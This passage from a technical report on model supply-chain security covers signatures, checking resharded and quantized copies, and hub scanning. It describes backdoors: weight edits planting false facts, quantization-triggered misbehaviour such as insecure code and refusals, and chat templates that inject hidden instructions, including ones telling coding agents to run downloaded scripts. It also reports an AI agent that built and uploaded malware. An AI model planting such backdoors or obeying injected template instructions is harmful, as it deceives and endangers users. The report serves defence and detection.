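CoSAI overstates the protection when it claims that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor altering a model. A compromised hub can still send an old version with known faults, or remove the signature, which works if users don't require one. Users are also at risk if they let the hub check signatures for them. Sigstore suggests that hubs could display verification results and sign models that are uploaded unsigned. Both would be convenient, but an intruder who controls the hub could display a false result and might be able to use the hub's signing system.

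### How signature checks go wrong

The most basic mistake is to accept any valid signature. Anyone with an email account can sign through Sigstore, so the people behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed their repository too. The user has to specify whose signature to expect, and should get that identity from the publisher's own website, not from the repository, because a signing address at a lookalike domain is as easy to miss as a lookalike account name. Saving the identity after the first successful check makes any later change easier to notice.

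Treating unsigned files as normal is probably the more common mistake, because few models are signed. If a program verifies signatures but also loads models that have none, an attacker only has to delete `model.sig` to avoid the check. Users therefore need a record of which publishers sign their models, and their software should refuse unsigned models from those publishers.

Stolen keys are harder to deal with. A thief with a publisher's long-lived private key can sign anything until the publisher discovers the theft and users stop accepting the key. Sigstore avoids long-lived keys by using short-lived certificates, but a thief who takes over the signer's login can request a new certificate. In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, the attackers inserted their code while the company was building its software, and the company then signed the result with its own key. CoSAI cites this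 attack as an example of what leaked keys make possible, but no improvement in key storage would have stopped it.

A signature also doesn't cover files outside the manifest. The format lets users check only the parts they need, which is useful when a repository has the same weights in several formats. But if the publisher signs only the weights, an attacker could change the chat template or add a Python script that the loading program runs automatically, and the signature would remain valid. The safe rule is to load only files that the manifest lists, and CoSAI suggests that hubs could reject uploads that contain unlisted files.

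A program that checks only the signer's identity will accept anything that signer has signed, including an older version of the model or a different model from the same company. Users should also check that the model's name and version, or the hash of the whole manifest, match those of the model they meant to download.

### If the signature algorithms weaken

Signature checks assume that nobody can produce a signature without the private key. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They named no algorithm, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses affect the signature methods model publishers use. The companies said that the public faces no immediate threat and that the weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards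 designed to withstand quantum computers. Both plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

Hash comparisons are probably safe from quantum computers, because SHA-256 is not a public-key algorithm. Signatures do rely on public-key algorithms. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the US National Security Agency had told operators of sensitive government systems to make an inventory of the public-key algorithms they use.

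If someone learned to forge a publisher's signatures, they could sign a manifest of edited weights, and every check described above would pass. Users could still trust models they had already verified, as long as they had kept the hashes. Someone downloading an old signed model for the first time would need evidence that the signature predated the forgery method. A public log could provide the date, but the log's operator relies on signatures too. A hash that someone saved years earlier would be better evidence.

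Newer algorithms may not stay secure either. Otto reports that Anthropic, in separate research released that same week, had weakened the mathematics behind ML-DSA, one of the new signature standards, though without a practical break. An AI model had already found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, another signature scheme built to resist quantum computers, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), though the attack put no production systems at risk. Algorithms should therefore be easy to replace, and the OpenSSF format helps because it keeps the signature in its own file. A publisher can sign the same hashes again with a new algorithm, and users need only download the new signature.

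### Signing again for an internal registry

A company can check each model once, when it comes in, so that engineers don't each have to look up the right signer. It keeps the approved files in an internal registry, a private store that all its machines download from. The person responsible for intake downloads a pinned version and verifies the publisher's signature or, if there isn't one, compares the files' hashes with those in the publisher's own repository. They then sign the files with the company's key. CoSAI recommends verifying a signature both right after download and immediately before a program loads the model. Machines inside the company can use the same rule for both checks and accept only the company's signature.

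This removes the problem of unsigned models, at least inside the company. Everything in the registry has a signature, so a missing one is always an error. The company can enforce other rules in the registry, such as refusing file formats that can run code. The company also keeps its copy if the publisher deletes the repository or a stranger takes over the name.

The company's signature means only that someone there approved these exact files, so the company should also store the publisher's signature and the original hashes to let an auditor repeat the check. The signing key becomes an attractive target for attackers, and a bad file approved by mistake at intake will spread to every machine. Signatures also stay valid after someone finds a fault in a model, so the company needs a list of withdrawn versions that its machines check before loading anything. If the company quantizes a model for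 its own hardware, the publisher's hashes no longer match the new files, so it has to rely on its own conversion when it signs them.

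## Checking resharded, converted and quantized copies against the original

A 4-bit copy won't match the publisher's hashes whether or not its weights were also edited, so the user has to work out what the claimed operation would have produced from the publisher's weights and compare the copy with that. This is easy for operations such as splitting a model into different files, which involves no arithmetic. Quantization is harder to check because it involves billions of small calculations whose last digits can depend on the processor.

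### Resharded copies

Someone who republishes a large model may split it into files, or shards, differently from the original publisher, for example to fit a storage system's file size limit. Each safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, number format, shape and position of every tensor in it. Moving a tensor to another file therefore changes the hashes of both files, even though the weights stay the same.

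The user can get around this by hashing each tensor separately. The following program compares two folders:

```python
import glob, hashlib, torch
from safetensors import safe_open

def tensor_hashes(folder):
    found = {}
    for path in glob.glob(folder + "/*.safetensors"):
        with safe_open(path, framework="pt") as f:
            for name in f.keys():
                assert name not in found, "duplicate: " + name
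                t = f.get_tensor(name)
                data = t.contiguous().reshape(-1).view(torch.uint8).numpy().tobytes()
                found[name] = (t.dtype, t.shape, hashlib.sha256(data).hexdigest())
    return found

a, b = tensor_hashes("original"), tensor_hashes("copy")
print([n for n in a.keys() | b.keys() if a.get(n) != b.get(n)])
```

An empty list means all the weights are identical. If someone had made a rank-one edit to the copy, the list would contain the name of the edited matrix. The program stops if a tensor name appears twice, because a copy could contain both the original tensor and an edited one, and a separate index file would determine which one the model uses. The comparison covers only weights, so the user still has to compare the configuration, tokenizer and chat template by file hash.

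GGUF files need a different tool, *llama-gguf-hash*, which comes with llama.cpp, the open-source program the format was created for. It hashes each tensor in a file and ignores the metadata. By default it uses a fast 64-bit hash meant for detecting accidental errors. SHA-256 is the better option for users worried about tampering, since an attacker could probably construct an edited tensor with the same 64-bit hash as the original.

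Tensors have to be matched by name. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, rebuilt several quantized files from the original weights and first hashed the tensors in file order, which made every rebuild look different from the published file. When the comparison ignored order, five of the suspect files matched their rebuilds exactly. Comparing tensors also helped find copies. A quantized Phi-3.5 model in Ollama's library was byte-for-byte identical to two Hugging Face uploads with unrelated names, and the tensor comparison revealed a third copy that file hashes had missed because its metadata differed.

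### Changes of precision

Reducing weights from 32 bits to 16 loses digits predictably, because the program rounds each weight independently, so the user can repeat the conversion on the original and expect an exact match. This depends mainly on using the same rounding rule. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format that most language models use, the two available values closest to 0.1 are 0.099609375 and 0.10009765625. A converter that rounds to the nearest value produces the second, while one that cuts off the extra bits produces the first. If the copy differs from the user's conversion on about half the weights, the user should repeat the conversion with the other rule and look for an exact match. A user who accepts the copy because all the differences are tiny could miss an edit whose changes are just as small.

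Converting weights from 16 bits to 32 loses nothing, so the user can convert the copy back to 16 bits and compare it with the original. Converting from bfloat16 to float16, the other common 16-bit format, is exact for most weights, but very small ones lose digits or become zero and very large ones don't fit. The user should therefore convert the original to float16 and compare the result with the copy, rather than convert the copy back to bfloat16.

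### Conversion to another format

Converting safetensors to GGUF renames the tensors. For example, `model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.weight` becomes `blk.0.attn_q.weight`. For some models, llama.cpp's converter also rearranges rows of the attention matrices or combines many small matrices into one large tensor. The number of tensors can differ between copies that nobody has tampered with. Patodiya found 434 in Ollama's copies of a Qwen coding model and 435 in Qwen's own GGUF files, which store the output layer separately.

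It is easier to run the same converter on the publisher's files and compare the results than to write a program that undoes all this. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, did this for a GGUF copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by bartowski, an account that publishes quantized versions of other developers' models. They ran the converter version bartowski had named on Qwen's original files and reproduced the published 16-bit file exactly. A newer version of the converter produced the same tensors but different metadata. They tested this step on only one repository, but there is little reason to expect problems with others, since it mostly moves numbers and renames tensors.

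The metadata still matters, because it includes the tokenizer's settings. In 2024, llama.cpp's developers found that many older GGUF files lacked one of these settings, so the program used a default that was nearly always wrong. According to Patodiya, 26 of 305 files in a 2026 survey of Ollama's library still lacked it. Such a file could pass a comparison of all its tensors and still give worse answers than the original.

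### Why quantized copies are harder to repeat

The most common GGUF quantizers, known as k-quants, divide a tensor into blocks of 16 or 32 weights. They store a scale for each block and a small whole number, called a code, for each weight. The program that runs the model approximates each weight by multiplying its code by the block's scale and, in some formats, adding an offset.

The quantizer tries several scales for each block and keeps the one that gives the smallest total error. Suppose a block contains the weight 0.347. Dividing it by a scale of 0.1000 gives 3.47, which rounds to code 3, while dividing it by a scale of 0.0991 gives 3.50, which rounds to code 4. If the two scales give nearly the same total error for the block, a difference in the last digit of the computed error can change which scale the quantizer keeps, and therefore which codes it stores.

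Those last digits depend on how the processor rounds. In a white paper, NVIDIA gives an example that uses decimal numbers with five digits. The task is to calculate x² − 1 for x = 1.0008:

| Method | After squaring | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | 1.00160064 | 0.00160064 |
| Multiply, round, subtract, round | 1.0016 | 0.0016000 |
| Fused multiply-add, which rounds once at the end | 1.00160064 | 0.0016006 |

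Both rounded results comply with the international standard for this kind of arithmetic. A program produces one or the other depending on whether the processor has a fused multiply-add instruction and whether the compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions, uses it. Merging a multiplication and an addition in this way is called contraction, and it also causes trouble outside language models. 3GPP's *Compiler floating-point operation optimizations causing non-BE behaviour*, a bug report from the mobile phone standards organisation, describes a program whose output on ARM Macs stopped being bit-exact after a compiler began to contract by default.

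Liu and Tsai measured the effect on quantization by converting one 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to four quantized formats on an ARM-based Apple computer and an x86 Linux computer. Repeating a conversion ten times on the same machine always gave the same file, but the two machines produced different files for every format except Q8_0, an 8-bit format that doesn't search for the best scale. When they compiled llama.cpp with `-ffp-contract=off`, which turns contraction off, the files matched for all four formats.

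This setting barely reduces quality. Liu and Tsai found that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, an increase of 0.06% that is within measurement error. They tested only one model in one format on one set of texts, but other cases would probably not be much worse, since neither way of rounding is systematically better for choosing scales. The setting was not llama.cpp's default, and a proposal to make it the default was still open in September 2026.

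A user must know more than the build to repeat a quantization. A name like Q4_K_M describes a mixture in which most tensors get about four bits per weight and some get more, and a converter can change the mixture without changing the name. Many converters also use an importance matrix, a file of statistics collected by running the model on sample texts, to determine which weights to preserve most accurately. The software release also matters because developers change the default mixtures. Ollama's 2-bit Phi-3.5 file stores 32 attention tensors in a 2-bit format, but the release Patodiya used would store them in a 3-bit one. The rebuild matched all 197 tensors only after Patodiya restored the older choice of a 2-bit format for those 32.

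### None of 198 popular repositories records enough

Re-derivation means repeating a quantization from the original weights and checking that the result is bit-for-bit identical. Liu and Tsai asked how many popular GGUF repositories publish enough information for an outsider to re-derive their files. In August 2026 they took the 200 with the most recent downloads on Hugging Face, left out two that had no GGUF weights, and examined one file from each of the rest. They looked for the full-precision weights, the importance matrix if the converter had used one, the llama.cpp release, and the build details.

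None of the 198 repositories had everything. In 148 of them, the weights and any importance matrix were obtainable, so only information about the software and the build was missing. That count is generous because it includes repositories that only name a base model with public weights, which are the wrong weights for a fine-tuned model. Only 111 repositories passed a stricter test requiring a full-precision GGUF file in the repository itself.

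The result is zero partly because GGUF has no standard field for the compiler or processor, so Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards. They found the llama.cpp release on 19 cards, 18 of them from two publishers who use standard templates. One card listed some of the build settings, and none listed the compiler, the processor type or the contraction setting.

A user who has no record of the build used to convert a model can still guess it and redo the conversion. If the rebuilt file matches, the guess was right, because two different calculations won't produce the same billions of bits by accident. If the files don't match, the user can't tell without the record whether the converter altered the weights or used another compiler.

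### Rebuilding eight published files

Liu and Tsai next tried to rebuild two files from each of four bartowski repositories. These repositories provide more information than most, since each contains the full-precision weights and the importance matrix, and its model card lists the llama.cpp release. The table shows how many tensors matched. "Recipe" means the exact format of each tensor, which Liu and Tsai read from the header of the published file.

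| File | Tensors | x86, card only | x86, with recipe | ARM, with recipe | ARM, with recipe, contraction off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 441 | 252 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 | 141 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
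| Qwen3.5-2B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |

The information on the card was enough to rebuild one of the eight files. With the recipe, and with contraction turned off, seven could be rebuilt on x86, where the default build already leaves contraction off, and five on ARM. The two extra failures on ARM are harmless because they come from one tensor in each file that has all-zero blocks, and the two processors store those zeros as different codes.

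Liu and Tsai could not fully reproduce the 4-bit Qwen2.5-7B file. Bartowski made it with an older llama.cpp release, which is compiled differently depending on the machine's processor. Liu and Tsai tried six builds, and the best reproduced 170 of the 339 tensors. We can rule out tampering in those 170, but any of the other 169 might contain an edit that we can't distinguish from differences between builds.

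Among newer files, Liu and Tsai also rebuilt all 23 quantized versions of the smallest Qwen3.5 model once they had the recipes, and both files they tried from an IBM Granite model. All these files came from one converter, so the success rate across Hugging Face might be quite different. Patodiya also matched files from Ollama's library, which is independent evidence that ordinary users can re-derive some published files.

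The importance matrix was harder to reproduce. For the smallest Qwen3.5 model, Liu and Tsai had the full-precision weights, the exact sample texts and the stated software release, but none of the 186 sets of importance values they recalculated matched the published ones. The values were typically off by about one part in 18,000. Turning contraction off made no difference. The likely cause is that different processors add long lists of numbers in different orders. With five-digit arithmetic, for example, adding 0.00004 to 1.0000 twice leaves 1.0000, because each sum rounds back down, but adding the two small numbers together first gives 1.0001.

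The differences were small, but quantizing with the recalculated matrix still changed 141 of the file's 335 tensors. The converter therefore has to publish the matrix and its hash. Re-deriving the file then proves that the converter used this matrix, but not that the matrix is sensible. A converter could in principle choose statistics that damage particular abilities, and the re-derived file would still match.

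### Why a signature or a statistical test is not enough

Someone who quantizes a model can sign the resulting file, but the signature proves only who made the file, not that it is faithful to the original. If that person planted a false fact before quantizing, the signature would still pass the user's check.

Liu and Tsai suggest that converters sign a list of everything that went into the file: the hash of the source weights, the recipe, the hash of the importance matrix, the build and the metadata. Anyone could then test the converter's claim by repeating the conversion. A few independent rebuilders could publish their results in a public log, so that ordinary users would only have to look them up. This requires at least one honest rebuilder who actually repeats the conversion.

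When an exact match isn't possible, the user might check whether the differences look like rounding. Liu and Tsai tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In a 4-bit copy, contraction changed 0.22% of the weights, typically by about 0.014 standard deviations of the weights in the same tensor. Changing a stored code by one step typically moved a weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly twenty times as far. Random tampering is therefore detectable if there is enough of it. But a user who doesn't know the converter's build has to tolerate more variation from legitimate conversion, and could overlook up to about two million random one-step changes.

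An attacker would choose weights deliberately. Liu and Tsai changed entries for a single word in the table of vectors that the model uses to read and produce words. Every change was small enough to look like rounding, and the file passed all three of their statistical tests, but the edited model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". A similar edit changed the answer to a factual question, while a third attempt, on "two plus two equals", failed. Statistical tests are useful for finding accidental damage, but they give little protection against someone who knows which answer they want to change.

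### Why checking a sample of tensors fails

Rebuilding a whole model takes time, so a user might want to check only some of its tensors. Suppose a converter has altered one of the 339 tensors in Qwen2.5-7B, as a rank-one edit would. A user who checks 34 tensors at random has about a 10% chance of finding the altered one. To have a 95% chance, the user would need to check 323.

More generally, if m of N tensors are altered and the user checks k, the chance of finding at least one is

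P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With ten altered tensors instead of one, the same sample of 34 would succeed about two times in three. Sampling works well against widespread changes and badly against the small edits that an attacker is most likely to make.

Dividing the model into smaller pieces doesn't help much. A seven-billion-parameter model has about 27 million groups of 256 weights. If 100 of those groups contain changes, a user has to check about 810,000 groups to have a 95% chance of finding one, according to Liu and Tsai. Checking only the tensors that known editing methods change isn't safe either. Testing the 28 down-projection matrices in Qwen2.5-7B would catch an ordinary ROME edit, but a converter who knew about the test could edit a different tensor.

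Hashing every tensor takes little time by comparison. The 4-bit version of this model is less than five gigabytes, so hashing it at one gigabyte a second takes about five seconds. A user who has a rebuilt file, or a trustworthy list of hashes from somebody else's rebuild, has no reason to skip any tensor.

### Weights that misbehave only after quantization

Re-derivation assumes that the original weights deserve trust. Because quantization rounds weights, many full-precision models that can behave quite differently produce the same quantized model, or nearly the same one. An attacker can therefore prepare full-precision weights that behave well until they are quantized. An honest third party who quantizes them then activates the bad behaviour without knowing it.

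Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, showed that this attack works with GGUF. They prepared versions of three models and tested them in nine quantized formats. One version of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, wrote code without detectable security flaws 99.9% of the time at full precision, compared with 71.5% for Meta's original. After ordinary 4-bit quantization, its rate fell to 20.0%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 65.7% before quantization and 64.6% after, so a user who checked only general ability would not have noticed the problem. Other versions inserted a brand name into most answers or refused harmless requests once quantized. A single set of weights could work against all nine formats, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one a converter will choose.

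This attack requires training the model, which takes more work than changing a single fact. It is also less reliable than the headline results suggest. When Egashira and colleagues tried to insert the brand name under two other quantization methods, it appeared in only about 1% of answers. Liu and Tsai ran the published code on a 0.5-billion-parameter model in a preliminary test and didn't get a working attack. But the more recent *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) cites an attack that covers GPTQ and AWQ, two popular alternatives to GGUF's methods, and *AGENTQ* (2026) studies the problem in models that use tools.

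Every check described so far would pass, because the publisher's signature is valid, the converter is honest, and a rebuilt file matches the published one exactly. Testing the original doesn't help, since the bad behaviour isn't there. The user has to test the quantized file, in the format and with the software they will use.

The exact format matters because a backdoor can appear in one format and not in another. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) prepared translation models that never confused friend and enemy in tests at 16 bits but swapped them in up to 85% of cases after quantization. Whether the backdoor carried over from one quantization method to another depended on the method and the model as well as the number of bits. The test messages were synthetic, so the 85% figure may not apply to real ones.

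A useful test is to give both versions the same prompts and look for large differences in behaviour, such as a sharp rise in refusals or insecure code. Quantization alone changes some answers, but it shouldn't shift so many in the same direction. The test will still miss bad behaviour that appears only after quantization and with a rare trigger, for the same reason that benchmarks miss a small edit.

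Some defences can also disrupt the attack before it takes effect. Egashira and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing them restored the original rate of secure code. The right amount differed by model. Qwen2.5-3B needed ten times the amount that was sufficient for Llama 3.1 8B, but that larger amount began to reduce Llama's ability. *ReQOR* (2026) proposes a way to repair affected models. Either defence changes the quantized file, so it will no longer match an ordinary rebuild. A converter who adds noise should publish the random seed, the number that determines the noise, so that others can repeat the step.

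### Faithful copies that do not work

A quantized file can also be a faithful copy and still be useless, even when no attacker is involved. Patodiya tested 305 files from Ollama's official library on programming tasks and found seven that barely worked. Six solved none of 164 tasks, and the seventh solved six. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights, and every tensor matched, so Ollama had served exactly what the stated quantization produces for those five models.

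Most of the failures were due to the lack of an importance matrix. Adding one to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model raised its score from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks at three of the four broken quantization levels. The same recipe had worked without a matrix for the 1.5-billion-parameter version, so users can't assume that a quantized file works because one made the same way from a related model does.

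In the first version of the study, Patodiya compared the broken files with another converter's working copies and concluded that Ollama's conversions were defective. But the other converter had used an importance matrix, so the two sets of files came from different quantization recipes. A user who compares two third-party copies of a model can easily make the same mistake and suspect tampering when only the recipe differs.

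Tests for this kind of failure are quick. Patodiya's set of 15 programming tasks takes about 30 seconds on a good graphics card and caught all seven files. Measuring perplexity also works, with the worst file at 66,391 compared with 11.5 for the original. Milder damage is harder to detect. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) warns that models with fewer than about two billion parameters, when quantized below four bits, can still write fluently after losing the ability to define rare words. A separate test of that ability is advisable for anyone who relies on precise vocabulary.

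### Quantizing the original or trusting a converter

The simplest way to avoid doubts about a converter is to use a quantized file from the publisher. IBM converts and quantizes its Granite models in public automated workflows, and Qwen has released its own GGUF files for some models. The user can then check the file against the publisher's hash or signature without repeating the conversion.

If the publisher offers no such file, a user with enough disk space can make one in two commands:

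```
python convert_hf_to_gguf.py ./original --outtype f16 --outfile model-f16.gguf
llama-quantize model-f16.gguf model-Q4_K_M.gguf Q4_K_M
```

Users who convert and quantize Qwen2.5-7B themselves have to download about 15 gigabytes instead of less than five, and the work takes some minutes on an ordinary processor. They no longer have to trust a third party to convert the model, but they still have to trust its publisher and the developers of llama.cpp. Below four bits, they should also make an importance matrix, which takes more memory because it requires running the full-precision model on sample texts. Users with small computers may be unable to do this, and for a model with 400 billion parameters the original alone takes up 800 gigabytes.

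For such models, most people will have to trust a converter. It makes sense to choose one who publishes the full-precision GGUF file, the importance matrix and the software release, because others can then repeat the work even if the user never does. A converter whose work can be checked has more reason to be careful, although that is weaker evidence than an actual rebuild. A long record and many downloads are weaker evidence still, since most people who downloaded the files probably never compared any tensors.

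A company that serves one quantized model to thousands of customers can put more work into checking it. It can quantize the verified original on a machine it controls, with floating-point contraction turned off, and store the recipe, importance matrix, llama.cpp release and build settings with the result. A second employee can then repeat the job on a different machine and compare the hash of every tensor before anyone signs the file for the internal registry.

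## Scanning and moderating uploads on model hubs

A company with thousands of customers has the resources to rebuild a quantized file, but most individuals won't do that for every model they try. A hub could check each upload once for everyone who downloads it, but the number of uploads makes this difficult. Users created two million new repositories in the first ten months of 2026, or about 6,600 a day, so Hugging Face relies mainly on automated scanners and reports from outsiders.

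### What the scanners inspect

The hub scans every file for malware at every commit, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. The scan can take a few minutes. If it finds an unsafe file, the hub warns users and advises the owner to remove it, so the file may stay on the hub. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, list four checks: a search for byte patterns from known malware, a check for files that run code when a program opens them, and two scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog.

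Most files that run code use pickle, a format in which Python programs save data. PyTorch, a popular library for building language models, has long used it for weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved data. One of these instructions can call almost any Python function, including one that runs system commands, so loading the file can start an attacker's program. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the hub lists the functions each pickle file would import. A file of weights doesn't need the function that runs system commands, so seeing it on the list is grounds for suspicion.

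Harmless models can contain code too, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* points out. JFrog built its scanner partly because the earlier ones raised so many false alarms. Results also differ between scanners. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* tells customers that Hugging Face may mark a model as dangerous when JFrog's own product doesn't, and vice versa.

A scanner must also be able to read the file. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a fake model from March that contained a plain-text command giving an attacker control of the user's machine. The pickle data was in an old container format that PyTorch could still load but the scanners apparently couldn't parse. Three days after the upload, each scanner had either reported no issue or not finished. The model had been downloaded 108 times when Hugging Face removed it following a report.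 Its only "weights" file was 10 kilobytes, although the configuration described a 24-layer model that would need hundreds of megabytes.

These scanners have nothing to match in an edited safetensors file, which contains no code to extract. Byte patterns work for malware because the same program turns up in many places, but a weight edit produces different numbers for every model, fact and layer. The edited tensor keeps its original name, shape and size, and its values stay within the usual range. The edit changes the file's hash, but so does any legitimate fine-tune. Scanners that work as designed will therefore report no problem with the file.

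### Models that bring their own code

Some models need Python code that isn't part of the standard libraries, so their publishers include it in the repository. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, runs this code only if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option to true, which lets a stranger's program run on their machine.

In October 2026, Pluto Security reported 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes how they posed as small test versions of Qwen2 and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards. The most popular, "MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny", contained no model. Its script installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker, disguised it as a Linux system process and deleted any rival miners it found.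 Some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

This repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, and Hugging Face's scanners had passed it. They checked for known malware and dangerous file formats but did not detect what the Python code would do. The attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000, which suggests that far fewer than 28,000 machines mined cryptocurrency for long.

Detecting malicious Python code automatically is hard because legitimate programs also download files and start other programs. Language models may help. VirusTotal (2025), a malware analysis service, announced a partnership with Hugging Face and described a tool that uses a language model to explain what code does.

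Attackers can now automate their work too. On 24 November, JFrog found a new account that had published "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", a supposed model whose files stole passwords and access keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports JFrog's conclusion that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested it. The agent's test run sent its secrets to a public repository fourteen seconds after the upload, which is how JFrog learned so much about the attack.

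That first model carried the same malicious program in bundled Python code and in two pickle files of a kind that PyTorch has blocked by default since version 2.6. Five hours later, the account returned under a new name with a model that had no weights, so there was no pickle file for a scanner to inspect, and this model drew no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

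Leaving `trust_remote_code` off should have protected users in both campaigns, but the setting has had faults. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reported in June that a malicious configuration file could run code even with the setting off. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, describes similar flaws in Hugging Face's library for image models. In one, the library checked for custom code in one place and loaded it from another, so a file named `None.py` could bypass the check. Hugging Face fixed the Diffusers flaws in May.

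### Instructions hidden in the chat template

The chat template in a GGUF file is a small program that runs before every reply and produces the text the model reads. It can insert instructions that never appear in the chat window. Fogel and colleagues showed that adding fewer than ten lines is enough to create a backdoor. The altered template behaves normally until the user's message contains a phrase the attacker chose, then adds a hidden instruction in the position that models treat as most authoritative.

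The attack was tested on 18 models, with 500 factual questions in each condition. The trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction asked for plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the altered template barely changed accuracy. The attack leaves the weights unchanged, so a user who compared every tensor with the publisher's would find no differences.

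Fogel and colleagues also uploaded poisoned GGUF files to Hugging Face, and the files passed every scan. This is unsurprising, since a template is ordinary text and the attack uses only ordinary template commands. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a program for running models at home. Neither had committed to a fix when the researchers published.

People can read a template, so it is much easier to check than a weight edit. A hub could compare each template with the publisher's, but Fogel and colleagues consider this impractical for a whole hub because many people change templates for good reasons, such as adding a company's own instructions, and every such change would raise an alarm.

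The problem seems more manageable from their own figures. They counted about 180,000 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026, but only 3,130 distinct templates. At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in about 13 weeks. After that, the hub would need to review only templates it had never seen, and any new backdoor would be among them. The reviewing workload would then depend on how many new templates arrive each day, which they don't report.

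Software could do part of the template review. Fogel and colleagues propose flagging templates that search the user's message for a specific phrase and then add an instruction, and *BadTemplate* (2026) proposes asking a language model to judge each template. An attacker can evade a fixed rule by encoding the phrase in a simple way, but hardly any legitimate template needs to decode hidden text, so the presence of decoding is a reason for a person to inspect the template.

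### Five malicious files among 3.27 million repositories

Attackers were using poisoned templates by November 2026. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports that the Malspark project scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November and found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads between them. The title overstates the harm, since many downloaders may never have run the harmful part.

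Two of the models, uploaded by an account called Mir2k, had a program hidden at the end of the file. A GGUF file begins with a table giving the position and size of every tensor, and software that runs the model reads only the parts listed there. Anything after the last tensor has no effect on the model and triggers no warning, so an attacker can append a program there. Safetensors prevents this because its loader rejects any file with extra data after the last tensor.

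The hidden program gave an attacker remote control of a Windows computer, but it couldn't start by itself. Faisal reports that the account uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November and changed their chat templates on 26 November. From then on, the models began every answer with a command that would extract and start the program if the user ran it. Anyone who downloaded a file before the change got the program but not the command. Hubs therefore have to scan a repository again whenever it changes, as Hugging Face does.

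The other three models came from an account called timdedid and targeted coding agents, AI programs that can run commands on their user's computer. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains that the template responded to the words "What is" by instructing the agent to download and run a script.

The scan's figure of five in 3.27 million counts only two tricks, poisoned templates and hidden bytes. Faisal's statement that only five repositories were malicious is too strong even for ordinary malware. Five days after the scan, The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub* (2026) reported that JFrog had linked 201 model repositories to accounts promoting fake game cheats, some of which held the same bait pages. The scan provides no evidence either way about edited behaviour, because even a thousand copies of PoisonGPT, each with a different false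 fact, would have passed it.

### The base-rate problem

A detector for malicious weight edits that wrongly flagged 1% of honest models would flag about 30,000 on a hub with three million repositories. If each check took an hour, one person would need about 17 years of full-time work to review them all.

Nobody knows how many models on Hugging Face contain a malicious edit. Suppose 300 do, or one in 10,000, and the detector catches 90% of them. The reviewers would then have 270 real cases hidden among about 30,000 false alarms, or 111 false alarms for each real case. In general, the share of flagged models that are really malicious is

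sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

where p is the share of all models that are malicious, s is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of honest models that it flags by mistake. In this example the result is 0.9%. For half the flagged models to be malicious, the false-positive rate would have to fall from one in a hundred to about one in 11,000.

An hour per model is also optimistic, because a reviewer can't tell what flagged weights do by reading them, as they could with a suspicious script, and has no indication of which fact or trigger to test.

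The hub can reduce the work by checking only models that people use. The download figures from Hugging Face's summer report make the difference clear, assuming that they hold for the three million repositories and that a reviewer works 1,800 hours a year:

| Repositories checked | Number | False alarms at 1% | Review time for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,000,000 | 30,000 | 17 years |
| Those with at least 200 downloads | 432,000 | 4,320 | 2.4 years |
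| The 1.5% that receive 99.2% of downloads | 45,000 | 450 | 3 months |

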